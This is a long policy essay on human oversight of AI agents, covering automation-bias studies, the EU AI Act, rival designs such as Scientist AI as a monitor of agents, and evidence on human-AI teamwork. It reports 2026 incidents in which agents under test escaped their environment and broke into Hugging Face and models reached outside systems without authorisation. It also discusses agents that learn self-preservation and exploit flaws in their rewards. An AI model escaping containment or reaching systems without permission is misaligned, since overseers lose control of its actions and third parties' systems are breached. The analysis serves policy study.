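Green found that people usually cannot do what the documents expect. They follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police officers in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

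Human oversight is difficult partly because an agency buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that spotting those mistakes is harder than making the prediction unaided.

He also argues that oversight rules themselves do harm, because they reassure the public about tools that agencies should not use and shift blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man based on a face recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

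Green proposes a remedy he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses, such as face recognition by police. Walter (2023) similarly proposed that, under the AI Act, regulators should test human oversight and not rely on it where it fails.

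Some of the evidence Green cites favors human oversight. In one study, child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and in others people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's. He also deliberately included two notorious kinds of risk tool, which may make the policies look worse than a broader sample would. His remedy would also be hard to apply to agents, because an agency would have to repeat its experiments after each important update, and its approval could be out of date within months.

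### Newer tests of human reviewers

One of the best tests since then comes from the European Commission's research centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants. One group worked alone, a second had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

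The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. This warning came close to providing the awareness that Article 14 calls for, but it made little difference. These professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the second group followed the fair one. The group without AI favoured women, while the group with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

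Participants took the machine's advice only slightly more often than chance, so they were not simply obeying it. They were playing for a few euros, and the applicants had done a sums test or a lending game. Real recruiters have more to lose, though they face more pressure to work quickly. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

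People are better reviewers when the task comes naturally to them. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, including some that commercial software had wrongly matched. The volunteers rejected about 92 per cent of the false matches that passed at loose security settings, but only 79 per cent of those that passed at the strictest. Stricter settings produce fewer false matches, but the remaining ones are harder for people to spot.

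The strict setting is still much safer. In ten million comparisons between different people, the loosest band in the study would produce about 9,000 false matches, of which reviewers would accept about 765. The strictest band would produce about 90, of which reviewers would accept about 19. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because the volunteers in the study did not know what the software had decided and three-quarters of the pairs they saw were mismatches. The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches.

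The study is directly relevant to the two-person rule in Article 14. If two reviewers each independently accepted 21 per cent of false matches, both would accept only about 4 per cent. In practice the figure would be higher, because two people tend to find the same faces confusing.

Experts are prone to automation bias too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help. That figure doesn't show whether the AI reduced their errors overall. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. Choosing good overseers may therefore matter as much as giving them the power to override the system.

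In all these experiments, a person judges one output at a time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about standard models of human oversight, which assume that a classifier gives its result to a person. An agent, however, may take hundreds of actions before anyone sees a result. The closest test of agent oversight is Anthropic's study of permission prompts, in which most people let dangerous commands through.

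### The incidents of 2026 and what followed

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems without authorisation during evaluations, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. Article 14 would not have prevented any of these incidents, because it covers high-risk systems in use and these models were still under test.

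The companies responded first. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, after further incidents, it paused other training and tool use for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. No law required these pauses, and each company could decide when to end its pause.

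On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers companies should have: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The controls should also ensure that models don't hack into systems. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single method of testing. Still, Trump had resisted new safety rules, and the accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law.

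The incidents coincided with new powers in Europe. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brussels could demand access to the most advanced models from 2 August, with 36 people in its evaluation unit. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed the reports the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Civil society groups have since urged EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but the later dates for Article 14 still stand.

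California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, passed before the incidents, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. But the act treats loss of control as a critical incident only when it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count.

### Features, outcomes, audits and limits on autonomy

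The table sorts the main measures by what they prescribe and whether they limit what an AI system may do without a person.

| Measure | What it prescribes | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Features that let people understand, override and stop a system | Only for remote biometric identification |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human part in important decisions | Yes, though a token reviewer may be enough |
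| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | A choice of when to confirm purchases | Only where the provider has a conflict of interest |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls and audits | None |
| California's 2025 Act | Published plans and incident reports | None |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models resembles the accord. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) requires providers to make named parts of the company responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks.

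None of these measures requires a specific outcome, such as a reviewer catching a set share of planted errors. American car standards required specific outcomes from the start, through crash tests. Edakoth and colleagues' experiment shows that regulators could test human reviewers similarly. Without such a test, Article 14 can secure coverage, but a provider could comply by adding a stop button even if nobody presses it in time.

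Most of the measures also leave companies free to make agents as autonomous as they like. Article 14 requires oversight to suit a system's level of autonomy but doesn't cap that autonomy. The clearest limits apply to particular jobs, much as Dutch towns slowed cars street by street. For example, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork and some supporting tasks but bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own.

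That is contesting by law, because it reserves the work for people and lets AI assist them. It is also easier to enforce than a general cap on autonomy, since an inspector can tell whether a company is selling an AI therapist. But it cannot stop people from describing their depression to a general-purpose chatbot that is not sold as therapy.

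## Rival designs: collaborative AI and non-agentic AI

A law that reserves a job for people, as Illinois's does for therapy, works better if those people can buy good tools. Two well-funded start-ups, Thinking Machines Lab and humans&, say they are building AI for people to work with. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a different rival design, an AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own. The prospects of these designs depend partly on whether people with AI tools do better work than AI alone, and partly on what buyers and governments reward.

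### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. That July it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation from investors including Nvidia, AMD and Cisco, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The company says its mission is to build AI that "extends human will and judgment".

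Thinking Machines Lab's most distinctive work is what it calls an interaction model. In *Interaction Models*, the company argues that AI labs often treat autonomous work as a model's most important capability and neglect how people work with it. Most current systems wait for the user to finish a message, then take in nothing new until they have finished replying. The company's researchers think this makes people phrase questions like emails and save up their thoughts, according to VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?*.

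An interaction model takes in sound, video and text continuously. It interleaves input and output in slices of a fifth of a second, so it can listen while it speaks and comment on what it sees. A separate model reasons and uses tools while the conversation continues.

In the file clean-up, the records manager could talk through the contracts while the model watched her screen, and it might point out that she was about to delete the only signed copy. An agent would have sorted the contracts and reported back. However, the new design changes how she and the software interact more than it changes what the software may do, since she could still tell the background model to finish the folder while she went to lunch.

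When it was announced, the model scored higher than other voice models on tests of interactivity but lower than the strongest reasoning mode of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 on tests of intelligence. Neither kind of test measures whether people make better decisions with the model. It was not yet available to the public, but the company promised a limited preview within months and a wider release later in 2026.

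The company's releases are closer to the mainstream. Its Tinker platform lets customers fine-tune models, which means training them further for a particular purpose. On 15 July 2026 the company added its own 975-billion-parameter model, Inkling, and published the weights so that anyone could download and change it. Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, reports that the company admits Inkling is not the best model available and built it for firms to fine-tune. An accounting firm could turn it into an assistant for its accountants or into an agent that replaces some of them. The launch announcement, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), includes a section on agentic coding that shows a web app the model built from a single request.

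The next model, Inkling 2 Small, announced in early November, went further in that direction. It was trained by trial and reward on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The company says the model works better inside agents than its predecessor and checks its work without being asked. It also says the model is not fully optimised for conversation, writes too wordily and formats text poorly. The model accepts images but not sound, which an interaction model needs. The company could still combine the two lines of work, but so far it has put agents ahead of conversation in the models it sells.

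### humans&

Researchers from Google, Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Meta launched humans& on 20 January 2026 with $480 million in seed funding, at a valuation of $4.48 billion. The investors include Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Google's venture arm (Chowdhry, 2026, *Humans& Raises $480 Million Seed Funding At $4.48 Billion Valuation*).

Its founders are unusually direct about rejecting autonomy as a goal. Andi Peng told the New York Times that Anthropic, her former employer, liked to highlight models that worked alone for 8, 24 or 50 hours, and that this had never motivated her. Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood*, which quotes her, is sceptical of a humane message from a company with such investors.

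*On joining humans&* (2026) gives fuller reasons. Long unsupervised work may be fine, and even desirable, when somebody can specify the task perfectly. But people often don't know what they want when a project starts, and they find out by trying things and thinking again. The piece also argues that people get a great deal of meaning from having control over their lives. The argument about unclear goals is more useful commercially, because even buyers who don't care about meaning want the right product.

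Liberal.gr's *Humans&*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch, describes the company's plan for a model that would help teams map their disagreements and reach decisions. The model would ask useful questions, remember context for a long time and understand people's motives and relationships. The company planned to train it over long sequences of events and in settings with several AI systems. Developers usually reward an agent for finishing a task, whereas this model would have to keep a group's decisions consistent over time. But developers also use long-horizon training to build agents, so the method alone won't keep the company from building one.

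The company expected to launch a product early in 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Η startup Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης Humans&*, which cites Reuters. The clearest sign of a release is in Simplify's *Humans And*, a profile on a job site, which dates a model called Persimmon to 10 September and describes it as simulating group chats. It reports that Persimmon scored 60.7 per cent for coherence over 80 turns of conversation, against 98.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A job site is a weak source, but a simulator would make sense as an early step, because a model trained to collaborate needs somebody to practise with, and real people are slow and expensive. The risk is that the model learns to work well with simulated people who behave unlike real ones.

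If the profile is right, humans& has not shifted towards agents, but it has released a model of how people talk and not yet the tool to help them decide. Research prototypes such as Magentic-UI and Cocoa, which let a person and an agent share a plan, are further along towards such a tool, though they are still agents.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. It started with about $30 million from donors, a sixteenth of what humans& raised. Its main project is a design that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

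They argue that an AI becomes dangerous when it combines intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own. Developers train agents to imitate people, who have goals, or to earn rewards, which an agent might learn to obtain in ways nobody intended. Either method could produce an AI that tries to preserve itself. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals of its own, and its only actions would be answering questions.

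The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and judges how probable each one is. An inference machine then answers a question by combining the theories' predictions, and gives more weight to the more probable theories:

P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose the records manager asks whether deleting the folder called "old tax" would do harm. The system assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the theory that the accountants hold copies, in which case the chance of harm is 1 per cent. It assigns the other 10 per cent to the theory that the folder holds the only copy, in which case the chance of harm is 90 per cent. Its answer would be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 10 per cent. It would not delete the folder or urge her to keep it. These numbers are invented, and a real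 system would have too many theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum.

A language model learns to continue a text as its writer might have done. Scientist AI would instead look for the best explanation of why somebody wrote the text, which might be that the writer was mistaken or lying. A note in the folder that reads "safe to delete" would therefore raise its estimate of the probability that the folder is safe to delete, but would not settle the question.

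Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, so a larger system would be both safer and more capable. They see this as an advantage over agents, which may become better at exploiting flaws in their rewards as they grow. The claim depends on training working in practice as it does in theory. A network that approximates well on most questions could still be badly wrong on the rare ones that matter most.

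### Scientist AI as a check on agents

LawZero also proposes using Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. Anthropic's auto mode works similarly, but Scientist AI would give an explicit probability. Its designers also hope that a system without goals would have no reason to side with the agent.

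An average can hide a serious possibility, though. If the company blocked actions with more than a 20 per cent chance of harm, the tax folder would be deleted, because the average is only 10 per cent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed a more cautious rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The system multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts, then uses the estimate from the theory with the highest product. Here the products are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the system uses the second theory's estimate of 90 per cent and blocks the deletion.

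Under this rule, a far-fetched fear does not necessarily determine the estimate. A theory with a probability of 0.5 per cent that predicted certain disaster would have a product of only 0.005, lower than both of the others. The researchers prove that, under idealised conditions and with enough data, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk. This caution leads to more false alarms.

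Those two papers offer mathematics and a research plan, and neither reports how a large working system performed. So nobody can say whether Scientist AI would catch more dangerous actions than Anthropic's reviewer does. When LawZero launched, Bengio told the Guardian that it would first show that the method works and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. He added that the supervising system must be at least as smart as the agent it supervises. If he is right, building one would cost far more than $30 million.

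This second role, vetting agents' actions, changes LawZero's strategy. Instead of competing with agents by giving scientists a question-answering system to use in their place, LawZero would be making agents safer and easier to sell.

### Usefulness, and agents built on top

Many buyers want AI that does the work for them. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will beat systems that only advise, because a person who has to carry out each recommendation slows the process down. An agent can also learn faster, because it chooses which experiments to run and which data to collect. In the file clean-up example, Scientist AI could rate the risk of every deletion, but someone would still have to delete the files.

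The objection is weaker where the customer is buying an answer. A drug company might pay a great deal for well-calibrated estimates of which compounds are toxic, and its chemists already run the experiments. Bengio and colleagues mainly have scientific research in mind, and they suggest that the system could also estimate which experiment would be most informative. But companies buy agents mostly for other kinds of work.

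A harder problem is that anyone can build an agent from a good enough question-answering system. A short program could query the system for which of 50 possible actions is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the top answer, report the result and repeat. The program would then pursue a goal even though the system inside it has none. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could do this, so the design needs rules on access as well as a safe core. Lock-in worsens the problem, since companies already have the software for connecting models to tools and would need to change little.

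Some researchers also doubt that predictions are harmless. A bank may fail because a trusted system forecast that it would. A system rewarded for accuracy could learn to prefer forecasts that make themselves come true. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed rewarding such a system only when nobody reads its answer, so that it gains nothing by influencing people. This works for questions whose outcome somebody later observes. It is less useful for judging whether an action would have caused harm, because nobody can observe the result if the system blocks the action.

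### Do people and AI work better together?

Thinking Machines Lab and humans& assume that AI is more valuable when people stay involved. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested a strict version of that idea in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

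On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams did worse when the task was to make a decision. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they had an average gain of 0.19, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

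People and AI together did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The table gives two of the researchers' examples and a later trial with doctors.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written medical cases (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

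One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. Someone who knows birds will notice an absurd suggestion about one, but someone who can barely tell real reviews from fake ones has no basis for overruling the software. Green found the same problem in government agencies.

Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, and a company may not know in advance which one is better. Most of the experiments asked a person to make the whole decision after seeing the AI's advice. Very few gave people and AI separate parts of a job, as most offices would.

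### Evidence from stronger models

The doctors in the table came from a 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh at Stanford, in which 50 doctors diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4. The same group then tested decisions about treatment, where there is often no single right answer. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a trial of 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so there was no sign that adding a doctor improved on the model's performance.

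Members of the public did much worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Given the same descriptions, the models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important symptoms, or chose wrongly when a model offered one good suggestion among several poor ones. A model that asked better questions might have closed much of that gap, so the study is the strongest evidence for the kind of product humans& describes.

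Results for creative and professional work are more favourable. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) studied 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developing product ideas. One person with AI matched a pair without it, and pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), people preferred the work of agents that consulted a user to that of agents that ran alone 86 per cent of the time for travel plans, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for reviews of research. Those figures cover only the cases in which the agent delivered a result.

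Trials with programmers show how hard the question has become to study. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original group were now about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. It considered the new figures unreliable because many developers would no longer take on work they might have to do without AI. That reluctance is a sign of lock-in to AI tools in general, though not necessarily to agents.

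None of these studies used the models on sale in late 2026. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, better models will leave fewer tasks on which a person improves the result. But in nearly all the tests, the researchers had already defined the task, so the results don't show what people contribute by deciding what is worth doing, which the researcher at humans& emphasised. Most of the tests also measure average quality. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if she prevented a rare disaster, although Anthropic's study of permission prompts suggests that she probably wouldn't.

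### How people use Claude

The best record of whether people delegate to AI or work with it comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Claude sorts the conversations by type. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task or does little more than pass back error messages, and as augmentation if the user refines the work with Claude, asks it to explain something or has it check the user's own work.

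The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), found 57 per cent augmentation and 43 per cent automation. A second release in March 2025 found almost no change. By August 2025 automation was more common than augmentation, because the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task had risen from 27 to 39 per cent. In November augmentation was again more common.

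| Claude.ai conversations | Augmentation | Automation | Augmentation as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 54% |

The last column is needed because the shares in the first report add up to 100 per cent, while in the later ones a few conversations fall into neither group. On that measure, augmentation fell by eight points and then recovered five. Anthropic's March 2026 report, using February data, found another slight rise in augmentation.

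These figures describe the Claude.ai app, and much of the automated work happens elsewhere. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, 77 per cent of use in August 2025 was automation. In an April 2025 analysis of coding, automation's share was 79 per cent in Claude Code and 49 per cent in the app. Anthropic reports that coding work has been moving out of the app. This shift can raise the app's augmentation share even if nobody changes how they work. If the app has 1,000 conversations, half automation and half augmentation, and 200 of the automated ones move to Claude Code, augmentation's share in the app rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

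The index also counts conversations, not the amount of work in them, so an agent that runs all night counts the same as a question about a recipe. Claude sorts the conversations, and Anthropic has changed both the models that do the sorting and the products it samples. The app figures therefore show that many people still like to work alongside AI, but they are poor evidence of how much work agents do in total.

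### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks the market favours automation too strongly. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that researchers have followed Alan Turing in treating the imitation of people as the goal of AI. A machine that imitates a worker can replace her, which weakens her bargaining power, whereas one that helps her do something new makes her more valuable. The trap in the title is that if most AI imitates people, wealth and power will collect among its owners, and everybody else will lack the influence to change course.

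He blames the incentives that researchers, managers and governments face. Of these, taxes are the easiest to measure. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent, and equipment and software at about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts.

In a simplified example, tax adds 30 per cent to the cost of a worker and 5 per cent to the cost of software. A worker who does a job for $100 before tax costs the employer $130, while software that does the same job for $120 before tax costs $126. The employer buys the software, although it uses more resources than the worker would have.

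The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in *Do we want less automation?* (2023) that automation and augmentation need not be opposites, because automating one person's skill can augment many others. Satellite navigation automated the street knowledge that taxi drivers spent years acquiring, and it let many people without that knowledge drive for a living. The same tool can therefore be good for some workers and bad for others.

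### Scoring a person and an AI together

Benchmarks are one of the incentives Brynjolfsson criticises. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts judge whether a model's work is as good as a professional's, and METR's best-known measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself. In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) proposed "centaur evaluations" as an alternative. A person and an AI do the task together and receive a joint score, so developers would compete to make people more capable.

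For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer questions from a standard benchmark in conversation with a model. The model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed results from 667 of these participants and found that skill at working with AI is distinct from skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at imagining another's point of view benefited more from using the AI.

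Such tests are slow and expensive. Developers can run an ordinary benchmark overnight, but a joint test needs hundreds of people each time the model changes, and the score depends on who takes part. Simulated users cost less, but like the one used to test Magentic-UI, they don't get bored as real people do. So far, joint tests have been mostly limited to academic research, and companies still announce new models with scores from tests of the model working alone.

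### Proposals for pro-worker AI

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, economists at MIT, proposed policies to address similar concerns in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023). They would equalise the taxes on employing people and on owning equipment or algorithms, update workplace rules to limit surveillance, and spend more federal money on research into technology that complements people. They also want a government centre of AI expertise that could advise on whether tools sold as helping teachers or nurses do help them.

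*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by three economists, distinguishes kinds of technology by their effect on the value of human expertise. Tools that let less skilled people do expert work may help them but lower experts' pay. The clearest gains for workers come from technology that creates new tasks that employers need people to do. An electrician who uses AI to diagnose unfamiliar equipment could take on repairs that used to require a specialist.

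Equal taxes would be the simplest change to administer, because officials would not have to decide which products count as pro-worker. Research grants would require that judgement, which is difficult for a model like Inkling that can become an assistant or an agent after it is sold. But higher taxes on equipment would also fall on machines that make workers more productive.

Governments have adopted little of this, and American tax law has moved the other way. In July 2025 Congress made permanent a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. Collective bargaining has come closest to the economists' aims. The contract that Hollywood's screenwriters won in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, let a writer use AI with the studio's consent but barred the studio from requiring it.

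## Dividing effort between the two strategies

A foundation with two million dollars for agent safety has to decide how to divide it between safeguards and alternatives. Three texts from early 2025 set out the main arguments, and a short formula helps show which facts the decision depends on.

### The case for limiting autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risk increases as people hand more control to an agent. All four worked at Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

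They rank AI systems by how much the software decides. At the lowest of five levels, a program displays what a model writes. At the fourth, the model chooses which of the available tools to use and when to stop. At the highest, which they call full autonomy, it writes new code and runs it. Developers can limit what an agent does with tools they wrote, for example by blocking messages to outsiders, but an agent that writes its own tools could cause a security breach that nobody foresaw.

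Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from product pages, industry surveys and news reports, then considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values. They judged that privacy, safety and security would only get worse, while efficiency could improve or deteriorate depending on the agent's accuracy. Their conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit is stronger than their list supports, because they include more help as a benefit of greater autonomy. The list also doesn't measure how large any of the risks are.

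"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" makes a milder proposal than its title suggests. It accepts semi-autonomous agents and calls for reliable ways to override them, which is a way of making agents safer from inside. It is also unclear which products the paper would rule out. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Claude Code and Codex routinely write and run code, so whether they qualify depends on whether a sandbox or a list of banned commands counts as enough of a constraint.

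Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the best human level. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would allow carefully managed "Tool AI", his term for systems that lack one of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and Bengio's Scientist AI would be general and capable but passive.

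He doubts that people could control a system with all three properties. He compares the task to running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster than the chief executive. He also applies the lock-in argument to AI as a whole. He says the limits have to come first because a system is extremely hard to withdraw once companies have deployed it and others have matched its abilities.

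Aguirre would cap the computing power used to train and run a model. Only a few companies make the specialised chips this requires, so governments could check compliance. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems with all three properties, even if they had not been careless. Developers could escape strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This would reward both strategies, because a developer could either add strong controls or build a different product.

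He acknowledges that the caps would weaken over time. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, a system that needed all the computing power the caps allow today would need about a sixteenth of it in three years. He also concedes that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an agent.

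### The case for safeguards around agents

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to spread. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, they compare most research on making agents safer to driver training, because it tries to improve the agent's own behaviour. They argue that agents also need an equivalent of traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

One proposal would link an agent's actions to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its owner, but reveal the identity only to those with a right to see it. Another would give agents their own channel into a website, so that the operator could close it during an attack without shutting out human customers. Rollbacks would let banks and other services cancel an agent's mistaken transactions.

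A funder with little money might begin with what Chan and colleagues call oversight layers, which detect when an agent needs outside intervention and let somebody step in. Oversight layers and rollbacks help the first company that adopts them, but identity numbers for agents are of little use until many other organisations recognise them.

Chan and colleagues are unsure whether the market will provide enough oversight layers. Companies have a strong incentive to build these layers because the layers make agents more usable. But an AI company that earns money from advertising or purchases may not want to let users restrict what their agents view or buy. Bad infrastructure can also be hard to replace once it is widely used. For example, the system that routes internet traffic accepts claims about routes without verifying them. This let a Pakistani internet provider accidentally take YouTube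 down worldwide in 2008 while trying to block it at home. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version.

Later work has looked for ways around the adoption problem. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how to trace an agent without registering every agent in advance. An investigator plants a distinctive marker in material the agent reads, and the vendor then searches for it in its own systems. In tests on real agents, simple word markers worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to hide. For people who were trying to hide, the researchers used markers based on meaning, which survived paraphrasing and could not be filtered out without making the agent worse at its task. The method needs the vendor's cooperation, so it would probably miss an agent that somebody runs entirely on their own computer.

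Chan and colleagues also want safeguards because these would encourage people to use agents, much as secure web connections made online shopping possible. Mitchell and Aguirre might see this wider use as a drawback.

### A simple model of harm

Suppose that agents do a share *s* of some kind of work, and that a rival, such as staff with augmentation tools, does the rest. Without safety features, agents cause harm *a* per unit of work, and the rival causes harm *r*. Safety features prevent a share *k* of the agents' harm, where *k* is coverage × use × effectiveness. The average harm per unit of work is then:

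H = s × a × (1 − k) + (1 − s) × r

The table uses invented numbers, with *a* = 10 and *r* = 4.

| Situation | s | k | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents dominate | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Same, with better features | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Same, with some work moved to the rival | 0.7 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Agents are rare | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Same, with better features | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Same, but agents spread | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.5 |

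When agents dominate, better features reduce harm by 1.8, while moving a fifth of all the work to the rival reduces it by 0.4. When agents are rare, the same improvement in features reduces harm by only 0.2, while stopping agents from spreading reduces it by 1.0.

Features help only where agents do the work, so a small increase in *k* reduces harm by *s* × *a* times that increase. A small cut in *s* reduces harm by *a*(1 − *k*) − *r* times the cut, the difference between the harm agents still do and the harm the rival does. Increasing *k* therefore does more good than cutting *s* by the same amount whenever *s* is greater than 1 − *k* − *r*/*a*. With these numbers, *s* must be above 50 per cent if *k* is 0.1, but only above 20 per cent if *k* is 0.4.

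Backing the rival no longer reduces harm once *k* reaches 1 − *r*/*a*, here 0.6, because agents then do no more harm than the rival. Beyond that point, moving work to the rival increases harm. Each strategy can therefore make the other less valuable. For example, if agents dominate and a funder raises *k* to 0.6, also cutting the agents' share to 0.7 leaves H at 4.0.

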